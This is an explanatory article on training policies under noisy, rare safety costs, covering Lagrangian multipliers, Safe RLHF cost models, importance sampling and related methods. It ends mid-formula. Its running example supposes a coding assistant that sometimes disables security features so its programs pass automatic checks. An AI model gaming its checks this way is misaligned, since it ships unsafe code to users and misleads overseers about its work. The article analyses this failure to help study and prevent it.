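# Noisy safety signals and clean reward signals in policy optimization

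## Training a policy on a reward and a cost

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its actions. The system is called the *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each action available in a given situation. For a warehouse robot, the situation is a set of sensor readings and an action is a motor command. For a language model, the situation is a prompt, and engineers often treat the whole answer as a single action. Training shifts probability from actions that scored badly to actions that scored well.

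Policies are often trained on two scores. The *reward* measures how well the policy did its task. The *cost* measures how much harm it did; in the simplest case it is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) cite robotics, navigation and power systems as fields where engineers must balance performance against limits on harm. Chat assistants pose the same problem because they should be useful without helping anyone build a bomb.

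The cost tends to be a poorer signal than the reward. A delivery robot may complete hundreds of deliveries a day but hit somebody only once a year. It is easy to check whether a program passes its tests, but people can disagree about whether it is dangerous. There are exceptions, since people sometimes agree more readily about harm than about helpfulness.

### From a score to an update

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the policy gradient, the update at the heart of most of these methods, to roughly one line:

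change in θ ∝ A × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), x for the situation, y for the action and π(y | x) for the probability of that action. Moving the parameters in the direction ∇ log π(y | x) makes y more probable. A is a single number whose size sets how far to move them and whose sign determines whether y becomes more or less probable.

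Using the raw reward as A works on average, but slowly. Suppose the answers to some prompt receive rewards between 0.6 and 0.8. All of these rewards are positive, so the update raises the probability of every sampled answer, and the better answers come out ahead only over many samples, because their increases are slightly larger. Subtracting the average reward, say 0.7, fixes this. An answer with a reward of 0.6 now has A = −0.1, so its probability falls immediately. The gap between an action's score and the average score in that situation is its *advantage*. With the advantage as A, the policy gradient makes above-average outputs more likely and below-average outputs less likely. Subtracting the average removes a lot of noise and does not bias the update, because a constant times ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's own outputs.

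Somebody still has to know the average. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), on which many early chat assistants relied, trains a second network to predict it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the second network. It samples several outputs for the same prompt and scores them relative to each other:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

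This step is *group normalization*. If four answers out of eight pass a test and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each passing answer gets an advantage of +1 and each failing answer gets −1. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets that answer's advantage. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) describe GRPO as still the dominant way to fine-tune language models without a second network. They also found that dividing by the standard deviation distorts the balance between reward and cost when training uses both.

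### A fixed penalty or a constraint

The simplest way to use a cost is to subtract it:

score = R − λC

The designer chooses the weight λ before training and keeps it fixed. The policy update is the usual one, with R − λC in place of R. The weight sets how much reward each unit of cost cancels. If passing a task adds 1 to R, a violation adds 1 to C, and λ is 0.5, then one violation cancels half the reward for passing a task.

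Choosing λ is the hard part. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trained a language model with each of seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 and below, and of 5 and above, improved one of the two goals at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 brought smaller improvements, as judged by GPT-4, than the self-adjusting weight the paper proposed. These values depend on the scales of the two scores, so they do not carry over to other projects. In any project, though, a heavy penalty encourages *over-refusal*, the declining of harmless requests, because a model can nearly always lower its cost by declining to answer.

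The alternative is to state how much harm is tolerable and let training find the weight. The formal setting for this is the *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard model of a step-by-step task: states, actions, the probabilities of passing from one state to the next, and a reward. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which credits Eitan Altman's 1999 book for the theory, adds one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. With a single cost and a limit d, the problem is to

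maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R and J_C are the expected totals of reward and cost under the policy π, usually with a discount on later steps. The inequality is the *constraint*, and a policy that meets it is feasible. When the cost is 1 for an output or episode that contains a violation and 0 for any other, and there is no discount, J_C is simply the *violation rate* p, the share that is truly harmful. Girgis and colleagues use costs of this kind because a designer can then write the limit as a percentage. In their test world, a grid with patches of lava and an agent whose battery runs down, they set limits of 1% on stepping into lava and on letting the battery run low.

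Most solvers turn the constraint back into a penalty with a moving weight. λ is now the *multiplier*, and training alternates between two steps. The policy takes a policy-gradient step on R − λC, exactly as before. Then the multiplier moves, by a rule set out in OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a software library for safe reinforcement learning:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (measured J_C − d))

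Here η is the step size. If the limit is 2% and η is 5, a batch with 6% violations raises λ by 0.2, and a batch with 1% violations lowers it by 0.05. The maximum with zero keeps λ from becoming negative, which would reward the policy for doing harm.

In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) describe the value λ should settle on as a shadow price for harmfulness. Their objective also keeps the policy close to a starting model. They prove that, under this objective, the expected cost of the best policy never rises as λ rises. They also prove that if the right λ is above zero, the expected cost of the best policy equals the limit exactly, so the ideal constrained policy is as harmful in expectation as the limit allows.

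*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) cites a proof that alternating updates of this sort reach the optimal policy in the limit of infinite data. Along the way, the policy can repeatedly violate its cost limit. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out that the multiplier is a running sum of past violations, known in engineering as integral control. The sum keeps growing until the policy is back under its limit. By then it is too large, and it takes a while to shrink, after which the violations return. In one of their simulated tasks, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle out of step. To address this, they add two terms to the sum, one for the size of the current violation and one for how fast it is changing. According to OmniSafe, a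 large starting λ or a large η can reduce the agent's reward, while small values can leave it over the limit.

A fixed penalty requires only the differences in cost between outputs to be right, while a constraint also requires the level to be right. Adding 3 to every cost doesn't change how a fixed penalty works, because the advantage subtracts the average, but under a constraint it can make a feasible policy infeasible.

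### Learning both scores from comparisons

No formula computes how helpful or how harmful a paragraph is, so language-model teams fit a model to human judgments. Typically an annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A *reward model* R then assigns each answer a number, in such a way that the gap between the numbers predicts the annotator's choice. The usual link between gap and choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

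P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(R(y₁) − R(y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The model gives the recorded preference in a pair a probability of σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)), which is 50% for a reward gap of 0, 73% for a gap of 1 and 88% for a gap of 2. Fitting the model means adjusting its parameters to minimize the average of −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)) over the collected pairs. A pair with a gap of 2 adds 0.13 to this loss if the model orders it correctly and 2.13 if it doesn't, so the pairs that the model gets wrong influence the fit most.

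The formula uses only the gaps between scores, so it does not determine where zero lies. This matters for a cost under a constraint, though not for a reward. Dai and colleagues had to deal with it in Safe RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the design on which Chittepu and colleagues build. Their annotators first mark each answer as safe or unsafe, and an answer counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, including hate speech, privacy violation and self-harm. The annotators then rank answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A thorough answer to a prompt asking how to become a serial killer might rank high for helpfulness and low for harmlessness.

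The team fits a reward model to the helpfulness rankings by the Bradley-Terry loss. To the harm data it fits a *cost model* C, whose loss for a pair has two extra terms:

−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂))

Here y₁ is the more harmful answer of the pair, and s is +1 for an answer marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. The extra terms push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. This is mathematically equivalent to comparing each answer with an imaginary one that is on the border of safety and has a cost of 0. A limit on cost is meaningful because zero marks the border between safe and unsafe.

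PPO then trains the policy on both scores, with a multiplier that follows a moving average of the cost model's outputs. Ideally, every answer would have a cost of 0 or less. Dai and colleagues thought this too hard to guarantee, so they constrained the average instead. This is a weaker requirement, because very safe answers can offset a few dangerous ones. They started from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, and went through three rounds of collecting labels, fitting the two models and training the policy. On the team's own test prompts, the share of answers that annotators marked harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also found the final model more helpful than the original. This is good evidence that the method works when violations are plentiful, as they were here, with more than half of the starting model's answers harmful.

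### Four defects of a cost signal

Most policies that anyone would deploy provide far fewer examples. If a robot hits somebody in one episode out of 10,000, about nine in ten batches of 1,000 episodes will contain no collisions, and those batches are almost useless for learning which movements lead to collisions. A cost like this, which is zero on almost every sample, is *sparse*. *Rarity* is still the easiest defect to fix in principle, because the labels are correct and the estimates approach the truth as more episodes bring more collisions. The only limit is how many episodes one can run.

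*Random labelling error* is an accidental mistake, such as a tired annotator marking a bread recipe as dangerous. Dai and colleagues accepted a batch of labels if their own spot check agreed with at least 90% of the sample, and they considered perfect agreement neither achievable nor affordable. Having several people label the same answer independently reduces the error, because their mistakes tend to cancel. If each of them errs one time in ten, a majority of three errs about 3% of the time. Labelling more answers once each does not reduce the error rate. If 1% of answers are harmful and one label in ten is wrong in either direction, the share of answers marked harmful approaches 10.8% as the number of labels grows.

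*Real disagreement* between annotators looks the same in the data as annotator mistakes but has a different source. Suppose a user asks how to take a party drug with the least risk. One annotator thinks an answer could save a life, another thinks it would assist drug abuse, and neither has made a mistake. The Safe RLHF annotators agreed with each other about safety roughly two-thirds of the time, a figure that reflects both mistakes and real disagreement. Adding a thousand annotators would measure the split precisely, say at 60 to 40, but would not settle whether the answer is harmful. Someone has to choose whose view counts or train on the split itself.

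Last, there is *error in a learned estimate*. A cost model approximates human judgment, and a *safety critic* is a learned function that predicts the future cost of an action in a given state. In the first round of Safe RLHF, the cost model correctly classified 95.62% of test answers as safe or unsafe, compared with 84.54% in the second round. By then the researchers had begun to add prompts written to provoke harmful answers, and these harder cases may explain the drop. More data helps if it resembles what the policy now produces. But during training the policy shifts toward outputs with a low *estimated* cost, including those whose cost the model underestimates. A larger set of old outputs may contain nothing like them. Safe RLHF collects new answers from the latest policy in each round, which reduces the mismatch between the data and the policy's outputs but doesn't eliminate it, because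 the policy changes again as soon as training resumes.

### A running example

Real projects usually have several of these defects at once. For example, a coding assistant might receive a reward of 1 for each program that passes a set of automatic checks and 0 for each that fails. Occasionally it disables a security feature to pass the checks, which makes the output harmful. This usually works, so harmful outputs pass more often than harmless ones. The designer uses a fixed penalty. Nobody has time to read every program, so a second language model serves as the safety judge and flags the outputs it classifies as harmful.

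| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Outputs that pass the task checks | 50% |
| Violation rate p | 1% |
| Pass rate of harmful outputs minus pass rate of harmless outputs | 40 percentage points |
| Penalty λ for a violation | 0.5 |
| Harmful outputs that the judge flags | 80% |
| Harmless outputs that the judge flags | 5% |
| Outputs per group in GRPO | 8 |

The overall pass rate and the 40-point gap imply that 89.6% of harmful outputs and 49.6% of harmless outputs pass. A perfect cost signal would subtract 0.5 from the score of each harmful output, whereas the judge subtracts 0.5 from each output it flags, harmful or not. The judge fails to flag 20% of harmful outputs (*misses*) and flags 5% of harmless ones (*false alarms*). Its *net detection*, J, is the share of harmful outputs flagged minus the share of harmless outputs flagged, or 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. A J of 1 is perfect, and a J of 0 is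 no better than chance.

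## When violations are rare

To look at rarity alone, suppose for now that the coding assistant's safety judge makes no mistakes. The designer can estimate the violation rate p as the share of violations in a batch of N outputs.

The cost of a single output, 1 or 0, has variance p(1 − p), so the average over N independent outputs has variance p(1 − p)/N. This falls as violations get rarer, but p² falls faster, and an error only means something in comparison with p. Dividing the variance by p² gives the *relative variance*:

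relative variance = [p(1 − p)/N] / p² = (1 − p)/(pN)

The relative variance is the inverse of the signal-to-noise ratio, and its square root is the typical error as a fraction of p. For small p, the relative variance is roughly 1/(pN), where pN is the expected number of violations in the batch.

With the coding assistant's p of 1% and a batch of 100, the typical error in the estimated violation rate is 0.99 times p, or about as large as the rate itself. The chance that a batch contains no violations is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The designer needs 9,900 outputs to reduce the typical error to a tenth of p. Estimating the pass rate with the same relative precision takes only 100 outputs, because half of them pass.

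Noise of this size can also move a multiplier in the wrong direction. Suppose the limit is 2% and the true violation rate is 4%. About 9% of batches of 100 will still contain fewer than two violations, and each of those batches lowers the weight on the cost when it should rise.

### From the violation rate to its gradient

Training also needs the gradient of p. The policy gradient estimates it as the batch average of each output's cost times g = ∇ log π(y | x). Harmless outputs have a cost of 0, so their terms are zero and all the information again comes from violations.

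Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, work out the consequence. Let m be the average of g over violations and S the average of its squared length. The true gradient is pm, and the variance of the estimate is (pS − p²|m|²)/N. Dividing by the squared length of the true gradient gives

relative variance of the gradient = (S/|m|²) × 1/(pN) − 1/N

S is never smaller than |m|², so this is at least (1 − p)/(pN), the same as for the violation rate. The two are equal only if every violation pushes the parameters in the same direction by the same amount. A coding assistant can disable many different security features, so its gradient will be noisier than this minimum.

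With a 1% violation rate and eight outputs per prompt, 92% of GRPO groups (0.99⁸) contain no violation. All eight costs are then 0, so the group provides no cost gradient. If every output has an even chance of passing, all eight rewards are the same in only 0.8% of groups. That share is higher in practice because prompts differ in difficulty, but the reward still provides a gradient far more often than the cost does.

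The penalty of 0.5 adds to the problem. A harmful program that passes the checks scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, slightly above the average of 0.495 over all outputs, so the update encourages it very slightly. A harmful program that fails scores −0.5. The update still discourages harm overall, since the expected score of a harmful output is only 0.396. But nearly all of the discouragement comes from harmful programs that fail, which are about one output in 1,000, and 90% of batches of 100 contain none. With a larger λ, harmful programs that pass would also score below average, so the update would discourage every violation.

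### Constraints that use more of the batch

A safety signal of 0 or 1 loses information if the harm comes in degrees. In many control tasks, a violation means that a running total, such as energy used or time spent in a danger zone, has passed a limit. An episode that ended just under the limit and one that stayed far below it both count as 0, although the first suggests a much riskier policy.

Tangri and Calliess try to use this information. Let C be the total cost of an episode, ℓ the limit on it and ε the highest acceptable chance of exceeding the limit. The designer wants P(C > ℓ) ≤ ε. Methods for imposing this constraint differ in how much of a batch they use.

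An *indicator constraint* records only whether each episode went over ℓ. A constraint on *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) requires the average cost of the worst ε of episodes to be at most ℓ. This is stricter than necessary, so a policy that meets it also meets the original constraint. Tangri and Calliess's method, Canary, uses only the mean μ and variance σ² of the total cost. Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a mean below ℓ, states that

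P(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²)

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most ε gives

(1/ε − 1) σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)²

With ε at 2%, 1/ε − 1 is 49, so the average cost must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. This requirement is very cautious, but every episode with any cost helps to estimate μ and σ².

| Constraint | Episodes that inform the estimate | Relative variance, up to a constant |
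|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Those over the limit (share p) | 1/(pN) |
| CVaR | The worst ones (share ε) | 1/(εN) |
| Cantelli | Those with any cost (share f) | 1/(fN) |

These rates hold for both the constraint's value and its gradient. As the designer tightens ε, p has to fall too, so the relative variance of the indicator and CVaR constraints grows without bound. The share f need not fall. For example, if every episode uses some energy, f is 1 however strict the energy limit is.

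The proof assumes that episodes are independent and costs are never negative. It also assumes that costs among the informative episodes do not become far more variable as ε shrinks, that the mean and second-moment terms in Canary's constraint do not nearly cancel, and that the policy's distance from the limit shrinks in proportion to the quantity being estimated. The lower bound for the indicator gradient holds for every policy, so no assumption can remove it. The distance assumption matters a lot for CVaR because, when costs have a fixed maximum and the slack stays constant, the constraint's value can become easier to estimate as ε falls, though its gradient does not. Canary's practical estimates are also slightly biased, by an amount that shrinks as 1/N. In a simulation, the relative variance of the indicator and CVaR constraints rose as ε fell, while that of the Cantelli constraint stayed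 flat.

Tangri and Calliess then trained policies in three simulated environments with ε set to 2%. In EcoAnt, a walking robot has to move forward quickly on a limited battery. In PointGoal, an agent heads for a target while avoiding hazardous areas. In IcyLake, the agent crosses a four-by-four grid and gets a penalty of 1 for each visit to an icy tile. They ran each method with 30 random seeds.

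The baselines were unconstrained PPO, CPO with an indicator constraint, CPPO, and CVaR-CPO. CPO limits each update to a small region where its estimates should hold. CPPO uses a multiplier and CVaR, and CVaR-CPO combines CVaR with CPO's small updates. Each cell below gives the average violation rate, the share of seeds whose violation rate averaged 2% or less, and the reward, all over the second half of training.

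| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2% / 100% / 81 | 1.1% / 87% / 4.0 | 1.6% / 87% / 0.67 |
| PPO | 69.4% / 0% / 1321 | 51.2% / 0% / 69.0 | 30.8% / 0% / 1.0 |
| CPO | 3.0% / 0% / 203 | 6.0% / 0% / 12.1 | 4.1% / 7% / 0.96 |
| CPPO | 4.8% / 3% / 48 | 4.5% / 47% / 7.3 | 35.4% / 0% / 1.0 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8% / 0% / 123 | 1.5% / 87% / 6.4 | 2.0% / 53% / 0.93 |

Canary had the lowest violation rate in all three environments. It was also the only method to stay within the limit on most seeds in every environment, although CVaR-CPO matched its 87% on PointGoal. However, Canary earned much less reward than CPO. In EcoAnt, it earned 81, while CPO earned 203 with a violation rate only one point over the limit. Canary earned a third of CPO's reward in PointGoal and about 70% in IcyLake.

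It is hard to tell how much of the safety comes from better estimates. Tangri and Calliess credit both the steadier estimates and the conservative bound from Cantelli's inequality. The violation rate fluctuated less under Canary on PointGoal, where its standard deviation late in training was 0.6 points, against 3.1 for CPO. On IcyLake, though, Canary's 0.71 points were barely better than CVaR-CPO's 0.75. A method with noisier estimates might also keep violations under 2% if its designer set its threshold at 0.5%, and it might earn more reward.

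Cantelli's inequality is very cautious. The typical final policy was 6.1 standard deviations below the limit in EcoAnt and 5.0 in PointGoal. Both are less than the seven that the constraint requires, yet most of these policies were well within the 2% limit that the designer cared about.

Some earlier methods replace the inequality with a bell curve, but here that would greatly underestimate the violation rate. At 6.1 standard deviations, a Gaussian distribution predicts a rate on the order of one in a billion, and the real rate in EcoAnt was about two million times higher. In PointGoal, the real rate was about 30,000 times higher than the Gaussian prediction. Most episodes cluster tightly around the average, but the few bad ones fall much further from it than a bell curve predicts. A designer who trusted the Gaussian figure would think the policy had a large safety margin and could be optimized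 further for reward.

Canary is also unsuitable for the coding assistant, because it helps only when the cost is dense, meaning that f is larger than ε. If hardly any episode has a cost, f is as small as p and the estimates are as noisy as before. The extreme case is a cost of 0 or 1, which has mean p and variance p(1 − p), so the two moments add no information beyond the violation rate.

### The curse of rarity

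In practice, harmless outputs often add noise to the update, although they drop out of the cost gradient in the calculations so far. Liu and Feng (2022) argue in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that this noise is a fundamental obstacle to training self-driving cars.

Liu and Feng divide driving data into critical events, which make up a share ρ, and normal driving. The gradients from normal driving average to zero, but individually they are not zero. Averaging the gradients over all the data gives an estimate that is right on average, and so does setting those from normal driving to zero before averaging. However, if gradients are about as large in normal driving as in critical events, the first estimate has at least 1/ρ times the variance of the second, which is a factor of at least a million when one event in a million is critical. Liu and Feng think the gradients are most likely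 to be similar in size early in training, when the network's parameters are still close to random.

The coding assistant has a milder form of the problem. Its update uses R − λC, and 99 outputs in 100 are harmless. Chance differences in which of these outputs pass the checks move the parameters in ways unrelated to security.

Training only on critical events requires identifying them first. According to Liu and Feng, the policy has to see both crashes and near misses, where the car got into danger but avoided a crash, because the gradient depends on the difference between the two outcomes. Most of a crash recording may be useless, since nothing in it is dangerous until another road user does something unexpected. Dangerous moments also differ in weather, road layout and the behaviour of everyone nearby, so a few examples cover little of what can go wrong.

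Liu and Feng suggest two other routes. A system might use ordinary driving to reason about danger, as people do when they learn to drive in under 100 hours, or roadside sensors might make dangerous situations less frequent. Their argument is theoretical, and they report no training experiments. The variance calculation is sound under its assumption, but the benefit of training on critical events depends on how well one can identify them.

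### Oversampling violations

Instead of waiting for violations, one can produce them on purpose and correct for it afterwards. This is *importance sampling*. The designer draws outputs from a proposal distribution q, under which violations are common, and weights each by how much less likely it is under the real policy:

estimate of p = average of C(y) × π(y)/q(y), with y drawn from q

Suppose a proposal makes half of the coding assistant's outputs harmful without changing the mix of violations. Each violation then gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. For a batch of 100, the relative variance of the estimated violation rate falls from 0.99 to 0.01, the same as that of the estimated pass rate.

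The savings grow as violations become rarer. In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) calculate that measuring a one-in-a-million failure rate to within 1% would take 10 billion ordinary simulations. In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) tested a simulated car turning left across the path of another car, with a true crash rate of 1.7 in a million. Ordinary sampling would need about 1.76 million episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. They trained an adversary to control the other car, so that 75% of episodes ended in a crash, and their estimate settled after about 1,000 episodes.

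The estimate settled near the right order of magnitude, but no closer. Over five seeds, it was too high by 1.08 in a million on average, with a standard deviation of 2.88 in a million, which is larger than the crash rate itself. A competing method did worse, and its error was more dangerous because it estimated a crash rate close to zero, even though it also produced plenty of crashes. Xu and colleagues suspect that its adversary had found only some of the ways to crash. Weights that correct for how often each kind of crash appears in the sample can't account for kinds that are missing from it.

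Innes and Ramamoorthy ran into the same problem. They simulated a car that must brake when the car in front stops abruptly, using a camera system that sometimes fails to detect the obstacle. A crash requires many detection failures in a row. Ordinary sampling produced no crashes in 10,000 runs. Their adaptive proposal, which gradually learns where detection failures are both damaging and reasonably likely, produced 52 crashes in 100 runs and an estimated crash rate of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. A naive proposal produced even more crashes, 77 in 100 runs, but its estimate was about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸ because it generated sequences of failures that would practically never occur and missed the likelier ones. Nobody knows the true rate, but the higher estimate is far more credible because missing likely failures lowers the estimate.

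Good weights are hard to get for long sequences. The weight of an episode is the product of the ratios at each step, and a ratio of just 1.1 per step multiplies to almost 14,000 over 100 steps. A few episodes can then dominate the estimate. While training the proposal, Innes and Ramamoorthy dampen the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. The same difficulty arises with language models, whose answers may run to hundreds of tokens.

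Importance sampling also requires changing the probabilities of dangerous events by known amounts, which is realistic in a simulator. Both teams evaluated a fixed policy, and Xu and colleagues leave training for future work. Training is harder because the proposal distribution has to be updated as the policy changes. Language-model teams often use a cruder form of oversampling, as Dai and colleagues did when they added prompts written to provoke harmful answers. This gives the policy more violations to learn from, but without importance weights, the measured violation rate applies to the provocative prompts, not to ordinary use.

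### Gradients for the probability of staying safe

Another approach leaves the sample unchanged and looks for a less noisy gradient. In *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) require that a whole episode be safe with probability at least 1 − δ. The more common constraint, on the average share of safe steps, is an awkward substitute. To guarantee that 98% of 100-step episodes are safe throughout, a designer would have to require 99.98% of steps to be safe, because each unsafe episode might contain only one unsafe step.

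Their basic gradient multiplies the sum of ∇ log π over an episode by 1 if every step was safe and by 0 otherwise, so the policy learns only from fully safe episodes. Early in training, almost every episode contains a violation, and most updates are zero. Late in training, nearly every episode is safe and contributes a large update that is mostly noise, as in Liu and Feng's normal driving. Subtracting 1 from the multiplier removes the contributions from safe episodes without biasing the gradient, but it leaves the violation indicator, whose relative variance is at least (1 − p)/(pN).

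Chen and colleagues' improved version replaces the outcome of the rest of the episode with an estimate of the chance of staying safe from the next step onward. The policy can now learn from the first 79 steps of an episode that goes wrong at step 80. It can also learn from near misses. If a robot passes close to a wall, its estimated chance of staying safe might be 70%, and the update can discourage the move even if no collision follows.

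The evidence that this reduces noise is incomplete. Chen and colleagues prove that the multipliers, summed over an episode, have no more variance than before, but their proof leaves out the ∇ log π terms. They describe the lower variance of the gradient itself as an intuition. The method also assumes a good estimate of future safety. In practice, that means training a safety critic, which has to learn from the same few violations.

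### Spreading the cost over more steps

The designer can also define a denser cost by hand. For example, a robot could incur a cost for getting closer to a hazard, instead of a cost of 1 for entering it. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) tried this in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, after finding that an indicator cost left violations even with the limit set to zero. The paper used CPO and PPO-Lagrangian (PPO with a multiplier). Setting the limit below zero eliminated CPO's violations but greatly reduced its reward, and made little difference to PPO-Lagrangian.

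The first dense cost is how much closer a step brings the robot to the nearest hazard, or 0 if the step takes it further away. With this cost, CPO quickly reached zero violations but performed its task poorly, while PPO-Lagrangian came near zero violations and kept a satisfactory reward. A cruder version, which assigns a cost of 1 to any step that does not increase the distance, also eliminated nearly all violations, but reward collapsed under both algorithms. A third version reduced the total cost when the robot moved away, and violations persisted because the robot could offset a dangerous approach with a later retreat.

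Reward falls because the route to a goal often leads towards a hazard and then safely past it, and a cost on every approach penalizes this harmless part of the route. He and colleagues therefore searched for a better cost automatically. They represented it as a neural network with 41 parameters, generated 50 candidates, trained both algorithms with each, and kept and mutated the candidates that led to the fewest real violations.

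The winning cost, which is added to the original one, penalizes the robot only when it is very close to a hazard. It brought violations to zero in most tests, including tasks and robots that the search had not used, but again reduced reward somewhat. A hand-tuned safety margin three times the usual size also achieved zero violations but yielded much less reward. On a four-legged robot, CPO learned nothing useful with or without the new cost.

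All of this assumes that something measurable reliably comes before the harm, as proximity comes before a collision. The search also needs a simulator where thousands of violations can happen without hurting anyone. Security flaws in code have no obvious equivalent of proximity. One could penalize the coding assistant for every edit to a security setting, but many such edits are legitimate, and penalizing those would have the same effect as a false alarm.

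A model can sometimes learn a denser cost from coarse labels. *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) assumes that whole trajectories are labelled safe or unsafe, but that the steps that made them unsafe are not marked. Its method, TraCeS, gives each step a factor between 0 and 1 and multiplies the factors to predict the probability that the trajectory is safe. If four steps have factors of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.9, the predicted probability is 0.45. The steps' costs are the negative logarithms of their factors, here 0, 0, 0.69 and 0.11, so the third step gets most of the cost. An ordinary constrained algorithm can use these costs, with a limit that corresponds to a 90% probability of safety.

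Low and Kumar tested TraCeS on 12 simulated control tasks with eight seeds each. The true rule was that total cost must not exceed 25, but the method was given only the labels. Average cost stayed under 25 on all 12 tasks. The eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, each took between about 2,700 and 5,800 labelled trajectories. On seven of those eight, TraCeS earned 79% to 99% of the reward of PPO-Lagrangian, which was given the true costs and the limit. PPO-Lagrangian is an imperfect baseline, though, because it went over the limit on three of the eight. The learned costs tended to peak just after the running total passed 25, which suggests that the model had roughly identified the steps that caused the violations.

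The test conditions for TraCeS were favourable. A script applied the true rule to produce error-free labels, and the researchers trained the model to about 95% accuracy on existing trajectories before the policy started learning. The method also assumes that costs are never negative, so no later step can make an unsafe trajectory safe again. Most importantly, TraCeS locates the harm within a trajectory but does not make unsafe trajectories more common. If only one in 10,000 were unsafe, a random sample of 5,800 would more likely than not contain none, and the model would have no harm to locate.

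## Constraints checked on a limited sample

An unbiased estimate of the violation rate can be too high or too low, but the errors average out over many batches. They no longer average out once a designer uses the estimates to choose between policies. Of two equally harmful policies, the designer is more likely to keep the one whose sample happened to contain fewer violations. The policies that remain are therefore more harmful, on average, than their estimated violation rates indicate, an effect known as the *optimizer's curse*.

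Suppose a team has trained 20 versions of the coding assistant, each with a true violation rate of 2%. The limit is 1%, and the team checks 500 outputs from each version with an error-free judge. The expected number of violations is ten, and a version passes if it has at most five. Each version has about a 7% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is 74%. Versions that pass have 4.4 violations on average, a measured rate of 0.87%, which is less than half their true rate.

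Choosing by reward makes this worse, because the more harmful versions of the assistant tend to get higher rewards. Suppose ten of the versions have a violation rate of only 0.5%, so each has about a 96% chance of passing. If every 2% version gets a higher reward than every 0.5% version, and the team picks the passing version with the highest reward, it will pick a 2% version about half the time, even though nine or ten acceptable versions are usually available.

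Larger samples make it much less likely that a harmful version passes. With 2,000 outputs per version, a version that produces harmful outputs 2% of the time passes about three times in 10,000. Retesting only the winner on 500 new outputs takes less testing. The team's choice did not depend on this new sample, so a winner with the same 2% rate again has only a 7% chance of passing.

### A multiplier driven by noise

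A multiplier λ that is adjusted during training relies on the same noisy estimates, so it can fall when it should rise. Suppose the designer replaces the coding assistant's fixed penalty with a violation limit of 0.5%, half the policy's current rate of 1%. With a step size η of 5 and batches of 100, λ falls by 0.025 after a batch with no violations, rises by 0.025 after one violation, and rises by 0.075 after two. λ rises by 0.025 per batch on average, but 37% of batches have no violations, and the standard deviation of each step is 0.05. It takes 16 batches for the expected rise to reach twice the standard deviation of the total change, and during that time the policy can keep learning to disable security features.

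Designers disagree about whether to smooth the estimate. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) limits how often an agent overspends a budget. It uses the raw overspending rate in each batch so that the estimate describes only the current policy. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) uses a moving average of recent batches. If each new batch gets a weight of 0.3, a moving average cuts the standard deviation of the measured cost to 42% of the original. But the multiplier is a running sum, so each batch's error still enters it in full, spread over several updates. Smoothing therefore makes the multiplier change less abruptly but doesn't stop it from drifting, and it delays the multiplier's response by about two batches.

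Some update rules respond even more strongly to a batch without violations. In *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026), the multiplier λ grows in proportion to the average violation if a batch contains any, and shrinks by a fixed percentage if it contains none. Under this rule, the weight on safety depends on the batch size. Suppose the violation rate stays at 1% and each violation counts as 1. Increasing the batch size from 100 to 400 reduces the share of batches without violations from 37% to 1.8%, while the average growth per batch stays the same. The multiplier then has to become about 20 times as large before shrinkage balances growth, unless it reaches its upper bound first.

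Stooke and colleagues varied the step size η over a wide range in Safety Gym. As η grew, the oscillations in cost became smaller and faster and finally disappeared, but the reward fell because the multiplier λ swung between extremes. Their policy update divides R − λC by 1 + λ to keep its size steady, so when λ is very large, the reward has almost no weight and the policy learns little about its task.

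With the two terms that they add to the running sum, a design known as PID control (for proportional, integral and derivative), the multiplier is

λ = max(0, K_P × Δ + K_I × I + K_D × ∂)

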